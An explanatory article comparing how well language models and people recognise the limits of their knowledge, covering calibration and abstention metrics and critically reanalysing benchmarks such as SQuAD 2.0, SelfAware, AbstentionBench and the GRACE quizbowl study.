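# Do language models know the limits of their knowledge as well as people do? How the comparison is made

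## What it means to know the limits of one's knowledge, and how it is scored

Language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly estimating how probable each possible next word is. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers first fit a model to a very large collection of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many of its answers are right, but the wrong ones, which researchers call hallucinations, are usually written just as fluently and confidently, so a user who does not already know the subject has little way to tell which are wrong. Researchers are therefore interested in whether a model can recognise what it does not know, and either decline to answer or state a level of confidence that matches how often it is right.

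People have the same difficulty, and psychologists have studied it for decades under the name of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking and acting accordingly. Drawing on this work, researchers give a model and a group of people the same test and use the people's score as a baseline. The results are mixed, partly because "knowing the limits of one's knowledge" covers several abilities, and having one does not guarantee having the others.

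### Three abilities

One of these abilities is spotting unanswerable questions, which nobody can answer as asked because they lack information, rest on a false premise or have no settled answer. For example, "Why did Napoleon sell Brazil to Spain?" rests on a false premise, because he never did. A reader needs some history and a little care to reject the question, but doesn't need to examine the limits of their own knowledge, since the fault lies in the question.

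Spotting a knowledge gap is different, because the question has an answer that the person or model does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and his friends know the date, but the model did not, so the right response was abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

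Confidence is the probability that a person or model gives to its own answer being right. One way to judge it is by calibration, which is how well confidence agrees with accuracy. If a respondent is well calibrated, answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, just as it should rain on about seven in ten of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A respondent can be well calibrated without ever abstaining, and a student who recognizes every trick question may still bluff on the ordinary ones.

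*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, formalizes the same division. It treats whether a question has an answer as a function of the question alone, and confidence as a function of the question and the proposed answer. It adds human values as a further reason to abstain, which covers requests that are dangerous or that ask a model for personal opinions. Abstentions of this kind need to be left out of the count, because a model's refusal to explain how to make a poison doesn't show whether it knows how.

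### Watching people and models judge themselves

With people, the simplest method is to ask participants to rate their confidence after each answer, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a point on a scale. Another is to offer a "don't know" option and see who takes it. Some national examinations do this by taking marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE examinations, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, as examples.

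Bets can measure confidence without asking for a number. The experimenter offers a choice between a prize if the participant's answer is right and the same prize in a lottery with known odds. Someone who prefers her own answer to a 70% lottery, but takes the lottery at 80%, is between 70% and 80% confident. Bets also don't require language. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites experiments in which rats wait longer for a food reward when they are surer of a decision. Their waiting times follow a pattern closely matching the confidence ratings that people and monkeys give.

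For models there are four common methods, and each has its own trouble.

Abstentions in text are hard to count. Wen and colleagues distinguish five forms: the model says it cannot assist, disputes the question, lays out several views without choosing, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or declines for lack of knowledge. Researchers find these by searching for key phrases, or by having people or another model judge each reply. If a reply declines and then offers a guess anyway, researchers must count it as either an abstention or an answer, and their choice affects the score.

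Verbalised confidence is confidence that a model states in its answer, in words or numbers, such as "I'm 70% sure". It is the closest equivalent to a human confidence rating. But the numbers cluster on a few values. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites experiments in which three values accounted for more than 75% of the ratings on a 0–100 scale. A 0–20 scale gave more informative ratings.

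Token probability is the probability that a model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it produced. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probability the model gave to each of A, B, C and D. For an open question, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 had very low confidence about Kalai's birthday by this test, although each date it gave looked definite on its own. Steyvers and Peters note a parallel in one psychological theory, in which a person's feeling of certainty comes from how consistently the same candidate answer comes to mind.

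These methods can give different results for the same model. According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbalised confidence does. So a model may contain information about its own reliability that never reaches the user. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column for teachers from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that this gap may arise because people who rate model answers during training tend to prefer the ones that sound confident. The choice of method matters a good deal when comparing models with people, because human ratings are self-reports, as verbalised confidence is, whereas token probabilities are something an engineer extracts from the model.

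### Scoring abstention

Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and has an error rate above three quarters. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. A fair report therefore also needs coverage, the share of questions that a person or model answers instead of abstaining.

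Where a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, researchers usually borrow three measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of abstentions that fell on questions that really were unanswerable. Recall is the share of the unanswerable questions on which the respondent abstained. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

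Suppose that 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a respondent abstains on 50 questions, 30 of which are unanswerable. Precision is 30/50, or 0.60, recall is 30/40, or 0.75, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, so perfect recall cannot make up for very poor precision. Even so, the useless strategy of abstaining on all 100 questions gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. F1 also ignores whether the answers to the answerable questions were right, so a high score shows that a respondent can sort answerable from unanswerable questions but doesn't show that they know the subject.

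### Scoring confidence

Three further measures apply when each answer comes with a probability.

To calculate calibration error, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its size. An error of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group. The result depends somewhat on how the researchers draw the groups, and it means little when each group has only a few answers.

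The Brier score is the average over individual answers of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A respondent who always says 50% gets 0.25 however many answers are right, so 0.25 is a useful reference point.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not measure whether the confidence levels are too high or too low.

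In a ten-question example, respondents A and B each get six right. A states 60% confidence every time, which matches its accuracy but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. B states 95% on the six right answers and 85% on the four wrong ones. B is more confident when it is right, but its average confidence is 91%, far above its 60% accuracy.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
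| Average confidence | 60% | 91% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 31 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

For A, the Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. For B it is (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²) / 10, which is just over 0.29. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. All 24 are ties for A, and B gets every one in the correct order. Overconfidence is average confidence higher than accuracy, and on that count A is faultless and B is dreadful. The calibration error, with one group for each stated level, is zero for A and 37 points for B. (It exceeds B's 31 points of overconfidence because B is slightly too cautious on the right answers, and the error adds that shortfall where the simple average subtracts it.)

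Yet B is more useful, at least for deciding when to abstain. If we accept only the answers B gives with more than 90% confidence, six remain, all correct. A gives all ten answers the same confidence, so any cutoff accepts or rejects them all and can't separate out the four wrong ones.

B also does better than A once their stated confidence is corrected by relabelling. If "95%" is read as certainly right and "85%" as certainly wrong, B's Brier score falls to zero. A's score stays at 0.24, because A gives the same number for every question, and the best single number is the overall accuracy, which A already states. B's advantage depends on someone having seen enough of its past answers to know where the cutoff belongs, and ten would not be enough. A patient who hears "85%" once, from a stranger, has no past answers to compare it with, so B's overconfidence is a real danger to that patient.

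None of these measures captures only one thing. Liu and colleagues point out that calibration error and the Brier score mix discrimination with the general level of confidence. AUROC is also affected by how good the respondent is at the task itself. Meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, is meant to correct for this.

### When to abstain

Given a probability of being right, whether to answer depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose c points and an abstention earn 0. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns on average

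p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

and it beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranged, that is p(1 + c) > c, so the rule is to answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and it is always best to guess, which explains o4-mini's good accuracy. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a much harsher test, in which 11 models could answer "I don't know" and lost 100 points for a wrong answer, making the threshold about 99%.

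Applied to the two respondents, the rule gives these total scores over the ten questions:

| Penalty c | Threshold | A | B, taken at its word | B, with a 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The middle row shows the effect of overconfidence. B states 85% confidence on four wrong answers, which is above the threshold, so B answers and loses 12 points. A is calibrated, so its score never falls below zero, but at the higher penalties that is only because it has stopped answering. The six points in the last column come from discrimination, while calibration lets a respondent with no outside help work out where to put the cutoff.

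In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt for each SimpleQA question stated how the answer would be scored. It offered partial credit for abstaining, which after rescaling is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At a penalty of 1, their average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 per question. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

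The same experiment tested a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. This raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. Disagreement between repeated answers evidently held information about likely errors that the models had not otherwise used. The study had no human baseline, so it shows overconfidence against a scoring rule but not how people would have done on the same questions under the same rule.

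### What was known about people, and an early claim about models

Psychologists found long ago that people are usually overconfident, though the gap is widest on hard questions and can reverse on easy ones. Their discrimination, or ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, is better than chance but far from perfect. According to the APS summary, high confidence typically, but not always, goes with a correct answer. How well people assess themselves also varies by task. Steyvers and Peters describe evidence that some of the processes behind self-assessment are common to perception, memory and reasoning, while others are specific to one of them. Weak students often overestimate themselves and prepare too little, as Liu and colleagues recount. Training can improve such judgments, even in three-year-olds.

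Steyvers and Peters note that confidence which looks too high or too low can be the best policy for someone with particular goals, such as someone for whom a confident mistake would be especially harmful, so it may not be an error. All this makes "the human level" hard to define, because a baseline describes only the people who took the test, on that task and under those incentives.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that question-answering models such as Google's T5 were often right but poorly calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported better results with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved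 with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

They then had the models answer open questions and judge their own answers with the true-or-false method described above. P(True) was the probability a model gave to its answer being true. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the models' answers in general. They also trained models to predict, before answering, their probability of getting a question right, and called this P(IK), for "I know". An obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013 got a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the P(IK) to 78%.

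The "mostly" in the title is a substantial qualification. When the researchers replaced one answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This weakness matters because recognising that no offered answer fits is close to recognising an unanswerable question. P(IK) also generalised poorly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a test of completing story passages, where its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Its arithmetic results were somewhat like respondent B's, with a high AUROC of 0.93 but a mediocre Brier score of 0.19. When arithmetic and the other tasks were added to the training, the arithmetic Brier score fell to 0.04, while the AUROC, already high, rose only to 0.99.

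It was also unclear how much P(IK) reflected a model's own knowledge rather than the general difficulty of a question. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different texts. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on trivia questions that only it could answer and 0.41 on those that only the second could answer. The second model showed a similar gap, with higher P(IK) on the questions that only it could answer. P(IK) therefore reflected some self-knowledge, but not a great deal.

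Most of these experiments used models that had completed their first training on text but not the later stage that turns them into assistants. That later stage rewards answers that people prefer. A brief test of models that had been through it found them badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a setting called temperature to spread probability more evenly over the possible words. The products the public uses have had much more of this training. All the experiments judged the models against their own accuracy, and no people took the tests. Liu and colleagues surveyed later work and found the evidence still mixed: some studies report that models lack awareness of what they do not know, while others report that they have it, though often less than people do.

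## Questions with no answer: SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware

Unanswerable questions are a convenient way to test whether a person or model will decline to answer. Researchers can write them in advance and mark abstention as correct for everyone who takes the test, whereas gaps in knowledge differ from one person or model to the next. Two such tests, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, include human scores, and the researchers who built them reported that people did much better than models on both.

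### Passages that do not contain the answer

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a reading test. The reader gets a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. In the first version, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a program could do well by looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a date for a question beginning with "when". In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer, and called the result SQuAD 2.0.

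Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote up to five new questions for each paragraph of an article. Each question had to mention people or things in the paragraph but be impossible to answer from it. The paragraph also had to contain a trap, a phrase that a careless reader might take for the answer. One paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph never gives, and marked the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the trap. Other questions swap one name or date for another, or replace a word with its opposite. The best system scored at least 15 points lower on the handwritten questions than on ones produced automatically.

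A second group of crowdworkers then took the test. They saw the answerable and unanswerable questions shuffled together and knew to expect both kinds. They had about a minute per question to highlight an answer or mark the question as unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 responses per question and took the majority vote, breaking ties in favour of answering. The human score therefore measures the combined answers of a small panel. A typical member probably did worse, because voting cancels out many individual mistakes.

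SQuAD's F1 differs from the F1 for abstentions described earlier. For an answerable question, it measures how much the wording of the response overlaps with a reference answer. For an unanswerable question, it is 1 if the program abstains and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all questions. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains scores 48.9%.

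When SQuAD 2.0 launched, the human panel scored 89.5 and the best of three systems scored 66.3. The same system design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, 5.4 points behind people, so the unanswerable questions widened the gap to 23.2 points. This happened even though the systems had more preparation than the people. They had trained on more than 43,000 unanswerable examples, and the researchers had tuned each system's threshold for abstaining to maximize its score on a practice set.

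The human panel wrongly answered unanswerable questions less often than the three systems did. When it did, its answers matched the trap exactly almost as often, 46% of the time compared with 49% to 55% for the systems.

### How systems passed the human score

The gap closed in less than ten months. Stanford's leaderboard lists human performance as 86.83% for exact matches and 89.45 for F1. On 20 March 2019, an entry from the Chinese company iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology became the first to beat both figures, with 87.15% and 89.47. Its F1 lead of about 0.02 points is equivalent to roughly two questions out of 8,862. The entry was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, and the same team's single model was still slightly below the human score. A single model passed both figures that July. By June 2021, the top entry, another ensemble, had an F1 of 93.2.

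These systems may not have become better than people at abstaining, because the total score combines finding answers with recognising that there is none. Synced's *iFLYTEK & HIT Reading Comprehension Model Betters Humans, Tops SQuAD2.0 Leaderboard* (2019) reports that Yiming Cui, a researcher on the winning team, said the system did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave a single human score for both kinds. The system could therefore have passed people overall while remaining behind them on the half of the test that required abstention.

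The answer key also has errors. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions by hand, they found that the paragraph answered seven of them. If that rate holds across the whole test, a perfect reader would lose about 3.4 points for correct answers that the key marks as wrong. A system trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same pool of writers can pick up their habits, including the mistaken ones, while the human panel had only its instructions. So some of the systems' later lead may come from predicting the key rather than from reading more carefully.

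All of these programs were trained specifically for this test. They show that a machine can learn to recognise when a paragraph lacks an answer, but a general chatbot without that training might still fail to.

### SelfAware

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 can't be answered from the given paragraph, but other sources may contain the answer. A reader could find the name of the 1937 treaty in a library, for example. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) wanted questions that more reading would not settle. The "known unknowns" task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, already had a small set of these, with 23 pairs of answerable and unanswerable multiple-choice questions. Yin and colleagues report that the models in the original experiments barely did better than random guessing.

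For a larger test, they collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators judged each question independently, with search engines if they wanted them, and the researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. They then added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing quiz and reading datasets, choosing the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions. About 31% of the finished dataset, SelfAware, is unanswerable. The researchers sorted 100 of its unanswerable questions into five categories:

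| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| Philosophical | 23% | How God could come from nothingness |
| Imagination | 15% | What the fastest form of transport will be in 2050 |
| Too many variables | 10% | How long John's savings will last if he spends either 3 or 5 dollars a week |

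Yin and colleagues tested 20 models. For the comparison with people, they told each model in the prompt that it could reply "The answer is unknown" if a question was unanswerable. The models replied in free text, and a program compared short stretches of each reply with 16 reference sentences expressing uncertainty, such as "It is impossible to know" and "There is no right answer". It counted the reply as uncertain if the similarity to any of them passed 0.75, on a scale where 1 is identical. Each model's score was its F1 for detecting unanswerable questions.

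Larger models did better, and so did models trained to follow instructions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored highest, at 75.47%. Humans scored 84.93%, and Yin and colleagues concluded that a considerable gap remained.

### Two volunteers and a hundred questions

That human score is the average of two volunteers, who each judged the same 100 randomly chosen questions within 30 minutes, or 18 seconds per question. Two people are too few to represent people in general. Their task also differed from the models', because they only had to judge the questions, while GPT-4 had to write a reply and the program had to recognise any uncertainty in it.

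In a check on 100 replies from an older model, the program never classified a definite reply as uncertain, but it missed 15% of the uncertain ones. If it missed the same share of GPT-4's uncertain replies, counting them correctly would raise GPT-4's F1 to about 83%, close to the human figure. It probably missed a smaller share, because the prompt suggested a wording that was one of the 16 reference sentences.

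GPT-4 was also the only model tested on a sample of 100 questions instead of the full set. Its reported scores suggest how it did on them. It got 42.64% of the answerable questions right, which fits 29 out of 68 (if the researchers cut off the extra digits, as they seem to do elsewhere) and would leave 32 unanswerable questions. Its F1 of 75.47% is 40/53, which would mean that it recognised 20 of those 32, missed 12 and wrongly marked one answerable question as unanswerable. With so few questions, the margin of error on its recall of 62.5% is about 17 points either way. A nine-point gap in F1 could easily be due to which questions were in the sample.

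The volunteers' own results contain a bigger problem. Yin and colleagues give them in an appendix:

| | Volunteer A | Volunteer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 78.26% | 76.81% |
| Precision | 91.52% | 96.36% |
| F1 | 84.37% | 85.48% |

The recall figures imply that 69 of the 100 questions counted as unanswerable. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a volunteer identified. Volunteer B's recall was 76.81%, and 53/69 is the only fraction with a denominator of 100 or less that rounds to that figure. Volunteer A saw the same questions, and A's recall of 78.26% is 54/69. The precision figures fit this count if A wrongly marked 5 answerable questions as unanswerable (54/59) and B wrongly marked 2 (53/55).

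A random sample from SelfAware should contain about 31 unanswerable questions. Getting 69 by chance is practically impossible, since it is more than eight standard deviations above the average. But 69 is exactly the expected number of *answerable* questions. There are two possible explanations, both inferred from the arithmetic, and Yin and colleagues confirm neither.

The researchers may have drawn the volunteers' sample in some other way, so that 69% of it really was unanswerable. The human F1 of about 85% would then be correct but unimpressive. Calling every question unanswerable, without reading any of them, would give a precision of 69% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 82%.

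The other possibility is that the researchers swapped the two classes when they scored the volunteers, and so measured how well the volunteers recognised answerable questions. In that case, volunteer A called 59 questions answerable, 54 of them correctly, and the other 41 unanswerable. Volunteer A therefore recognised 26 of the 31 unanswerable questions and wrongly called 15 answerable ones unanswerable. Volunteer B recognised 29 of the 31 and made the same mistake with 16 answerable ones. Their F1 scores on unanswerable questions would be about 72% and 76%, about the same as GPT-4's 75%.

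| F1 on unanswerable questions | If 69 of 100 were unanswerable | If 31 of 100 were unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer A | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| Volunteer B | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 81.7% | 47.3% |

The swap seems more likely, since it explains the number 69 without any unusual sampling. If it is right, people and GPT-4 have nearly the same F1 score and the reported gap disappears, although they still made different mistakes. GPT-4 missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions and almost never rejected an answerable one. The volunteers caught nearly all of the unanswerable questions but also rejected more than a fifth of the answerable ones. Perhaps they mistook their own ignorance for a fault in the question, which would be easy with 18 seconds to judge an obscure piece of trivia.

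The two columns differ so much because F1 depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Let s be the share of questions that are unanswerable, r the share of those that a respondent recognises, and f the share of answerable questions that the respondent wrongly rejects. Then

F1 = 2sr / (sr + (1 − s)f + s)

A respondent who recognises 80% of unanswerable questions and wrongly rejects 20% of answerable ones would have an F1 of 71% on a test where 31% of the questions are unanswerable. With the same ability, the respondent's F1 would be 80% if half the questions were unanswerable and 85% if 69% were. F1 scores from different tests therefore can't be compared unless the mix of questions is similar. With SelfAware, there is reason to doubt that the mix was similar even for the people and the model being compared.

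### Whether a question is settled, and whether you know the answer

Even with a sound human score, SelfAware would reveal little about knowledge gaps. Most of its unanswerable questions test whether the respondent can tell that a matter is unsettled. You need to know roughly where the science stands to say that nobody knows whether there is alien life, but you can tell that a question about space or the deep sea is a matter of taste just by understanding it. A model can learn from its training text that people usually hedge on such questions, which requires no insight into what the model itself knows.

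Some of the labels also fit models and people differently. A person who would rather go into space can answer the question about space and the sea. To score well, the volunteers had to ignore that answer and judge what would count as unanswerable on a questionnaire.

Genuine knowledge gaps do occur in SelfAware, but among the answerable questions, where the scoring penalizes models for admitting them. Yin and colleagues assumed that the models would know the answers from training on Wikipedia, yet GPT-4 got fewer than half of them right. If the counts reconstructed above are correct, it answered 67 of the 68 answerable questions with no uncertainty that the program could detect, and about 38 of those answers were wrong. The true number of wrong answers may be a little lower, since the scoring looked for the correct answer in the reply and may have missed some that were worded differently.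 Each of these confident mistakes led to a higher F1 score than an honest "I don't know", which would have counted as a false alarm.

This is weak evidence from one small sample, but it suggests that GPT-4 in 2023 was fairly good at recognising open questions and very bad at recognising its own ignorance. The volunteers did not have to answer the questions, so we can't tell how often they would have bluffed.

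A better score for this purpose would count an abstention as correct whenever the respondent's answer would have been wrong. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) uses such a measure, called abstain accuracy. Some of its test sets contain only questions with definite answers, so the model should abstain only when it lacks the knowledge. Others also include questions that nobody could answer. The measure would work equally well for people if they also had to give their best guess whenever they abstained.

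In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) object more generally to labels that people have chosen in advance. They had five models write their own tasks, some they considered within their abilities and some beyond them. Each model then attempted 800 of its own tasks and could declare any of them infeasible. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were the most consistent, with their first and second verdicts agreeing on 80% of tasks. For GPT-4o, agreement was only 64% when the difficulty was missing or incoherent context. A model could misjudge itself the same way twice, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but when the two verdicts on a task conflict, one of them must be wrong.

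### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of unanswerable questions so far, avoids several of SelfAware's weaknesses but has no human score. It combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and the known unknowns from BIG-bench, and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. It leaves out SelfAware because that dataset's questions are not labelled by why they are unanswerable.

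AbstentionBench distinguishes six such reasons. The answer may be unknown, the question may rest on a false premise, it may be a matter of opinion, or the answer may have changed since the model's training. The last two reasons are that the question itself, or the information that comes with it, leaves out something needed for an answer. For example, an owner might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without mentioning the dog's weight. The sensible reply is to ask for the weight, which AbstentionBench counts as abstention.

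The researchers made some of the questions by taking mathematics and science problems from well-known tests and deleting everything before the final question. For example, a shortened problem might ask how many apples are left without giving the starting number. The original problems also stayed in the test. A model competent in the subject should solve the original and identify the shortened version as unanswerable.

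Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Three of the researchers labelled 300 replies by hand and reserved half of them for the final check, where the judge agreed with them 88% of the time. It missed 17% of the abstentions, about as many as SelfAware's program did, even though it was told whether each question called for abstention. The judge's errors matter more for the absolute scores than for large differences between models.

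Of the 20 models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average recall, abstaining on 71% of the questions where it should have. GPT-4o's recall was 69%. Most models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so their main fault was answering when they should have abstained. Size made almost no difference among the Llama models, where recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Yin and colleagues had found that larger models did better, but their series began with much smaller and older models, some of which could barely follow instructions.

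Recall varied enormously between datasets. It was nearly perfect on BIG-bench's known unknowns, where models had been close to guessing a few years earlier. (The two results are not strictly comparable, because the earlier test was multiple-choice and recall doesn't count false alarms.) Recall was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with all the information about the patient removed. The models had become good at admitting that nobody knows the future, but they still chose a diagnosis or treatment when they had been told nothing about the patient.

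In the MediQ experiment, people only labeled the models' replies, so there is no human baseline. MediQ is multiple-choice, and medical students have spent years learning to choose an option on every question, so some of them might well do the same here. The models' recall of close to zero shows that they are unsafe to rely on for such questions, but it doesn't show how much better people would do.

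Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the ordinary models they were built from. The extra training was the main difference within each pair.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
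| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models slightly more accurate and much less likely to abstain. Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one model and 28 in the other, an average of 24 points, which Kirichenko and colleagues give as 24%. It also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects on which such training concentrates. Often the model invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

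The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this happens because training that rewards only a correct final answer teaches a model to always give an answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the same incentive for hallucinations. But there is little direct evidence that the reward causes the missing doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu family of models after successive stages of training, and the stage that rewards checkable answers lowered average recall by only one or two points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. The large falls in recall come from two models, and other ways of training for reasoning may lower it less.

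A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model, with little increase in false alarms. Some of the failure therefore comes from how models interpret the task. A chatbot, like a student in an exam, may detect that something is missing and still treat the question as one that needs an answer.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leading companies have replaced them several times since. Relevant research published in 2026 finds similar weaknesses, though some of it also uses older models. *Answering the Wrong Question*, for example, tests four models from 2024 and 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and again attributes the poorer performance on unanswerable questions to the reasoning training. The models wrote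 at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, even though they could have stopped as soon as they saw that information was missing.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a smaller selection of 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 44.7% of which are unanswerable. A model that always abstained would have an F1 of 62% on these prompts, so the baseline for judging scores is 62% rather than zero.

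*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) deals with this difficulty by reporting results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, alongside the results of always and never abstaining. It tests three models that work with both images and text. With ordinary prompts, they almost never abstained, and each gave a wrong answer to more than 80% of the unanswerable questions. Asking them to reason step by step about whether to abstain helped with the unanswerable questions but reduced correct answers to the answerable ones. In the best single-model result with this method on questions about long documents, the model correctly abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 46% of the answerable ones, compared with 67% for a baseline that never abstained.

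## Quiz tournaments between people and models: GRACE

Every quiz question has an answer, so a player who stays silent does so because they don't know it. Quizbowl, an American academic competition, also makes players decide when they know enough to answer. A moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, from obscure to easy, and either team can interrupt at any point by pressing a buzzer. A correct answer earns 10 points. A team that interrupts with a wrong answer loses 5 points, and the moderator then reads the rest of the question for the other team alone.

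When IBM's Watson played two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, its confidence estimates determined when it responded, according to *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026). QANTA, a research project that organises quizbowl contests between people and computers, held its first match in 2015, according to QANTA's *Competitions*. The most detailed comparison of people with language models is *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which shares its name with the set of questions it uses.

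The answer to one GRACE question is Vincent van Gogh's self-portraits. The question opens with an artist who used a relative's genetic samples to clone a feature missing from one of the works (his ear, which this clue doesn't name), then describes a Japanese print on a yellow wall. Probably neither side knew the answer at the start, but GPT-4o acted as if it did, interrupting early with "Rodin statues" and losing 5 points. The human team waited for later clues, which mention a straw hat, a swirling background and a dedication to Gauguin, and won 10 points.

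### Each clue as a decision

Suppose a player's current guess has a probability p of being right. Interrupting now earns on average

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

points, which is above zero when p is more than one third. That is the earlier rule for abstaining, with a penalty half the size of the reward. But waiting is worth something too, because the next clue may settle the matter before the other side answers. If waiting is worth W points on average, the player should interrupt only when

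p > (W + 5) / 15

A player who expects 4 points from waiting should be at least 60% sure before buzzing, and one who expects 7 should be at least 80% sure. These thresholds ignore the help that a wrong answer gives the opponents. Players therefore have to reassess their own guess after every clue, without having to put a number on their confidence. But good timing also depends on judging the opponents, so a badly timed buzz isn't always a failure of self-knowledge.

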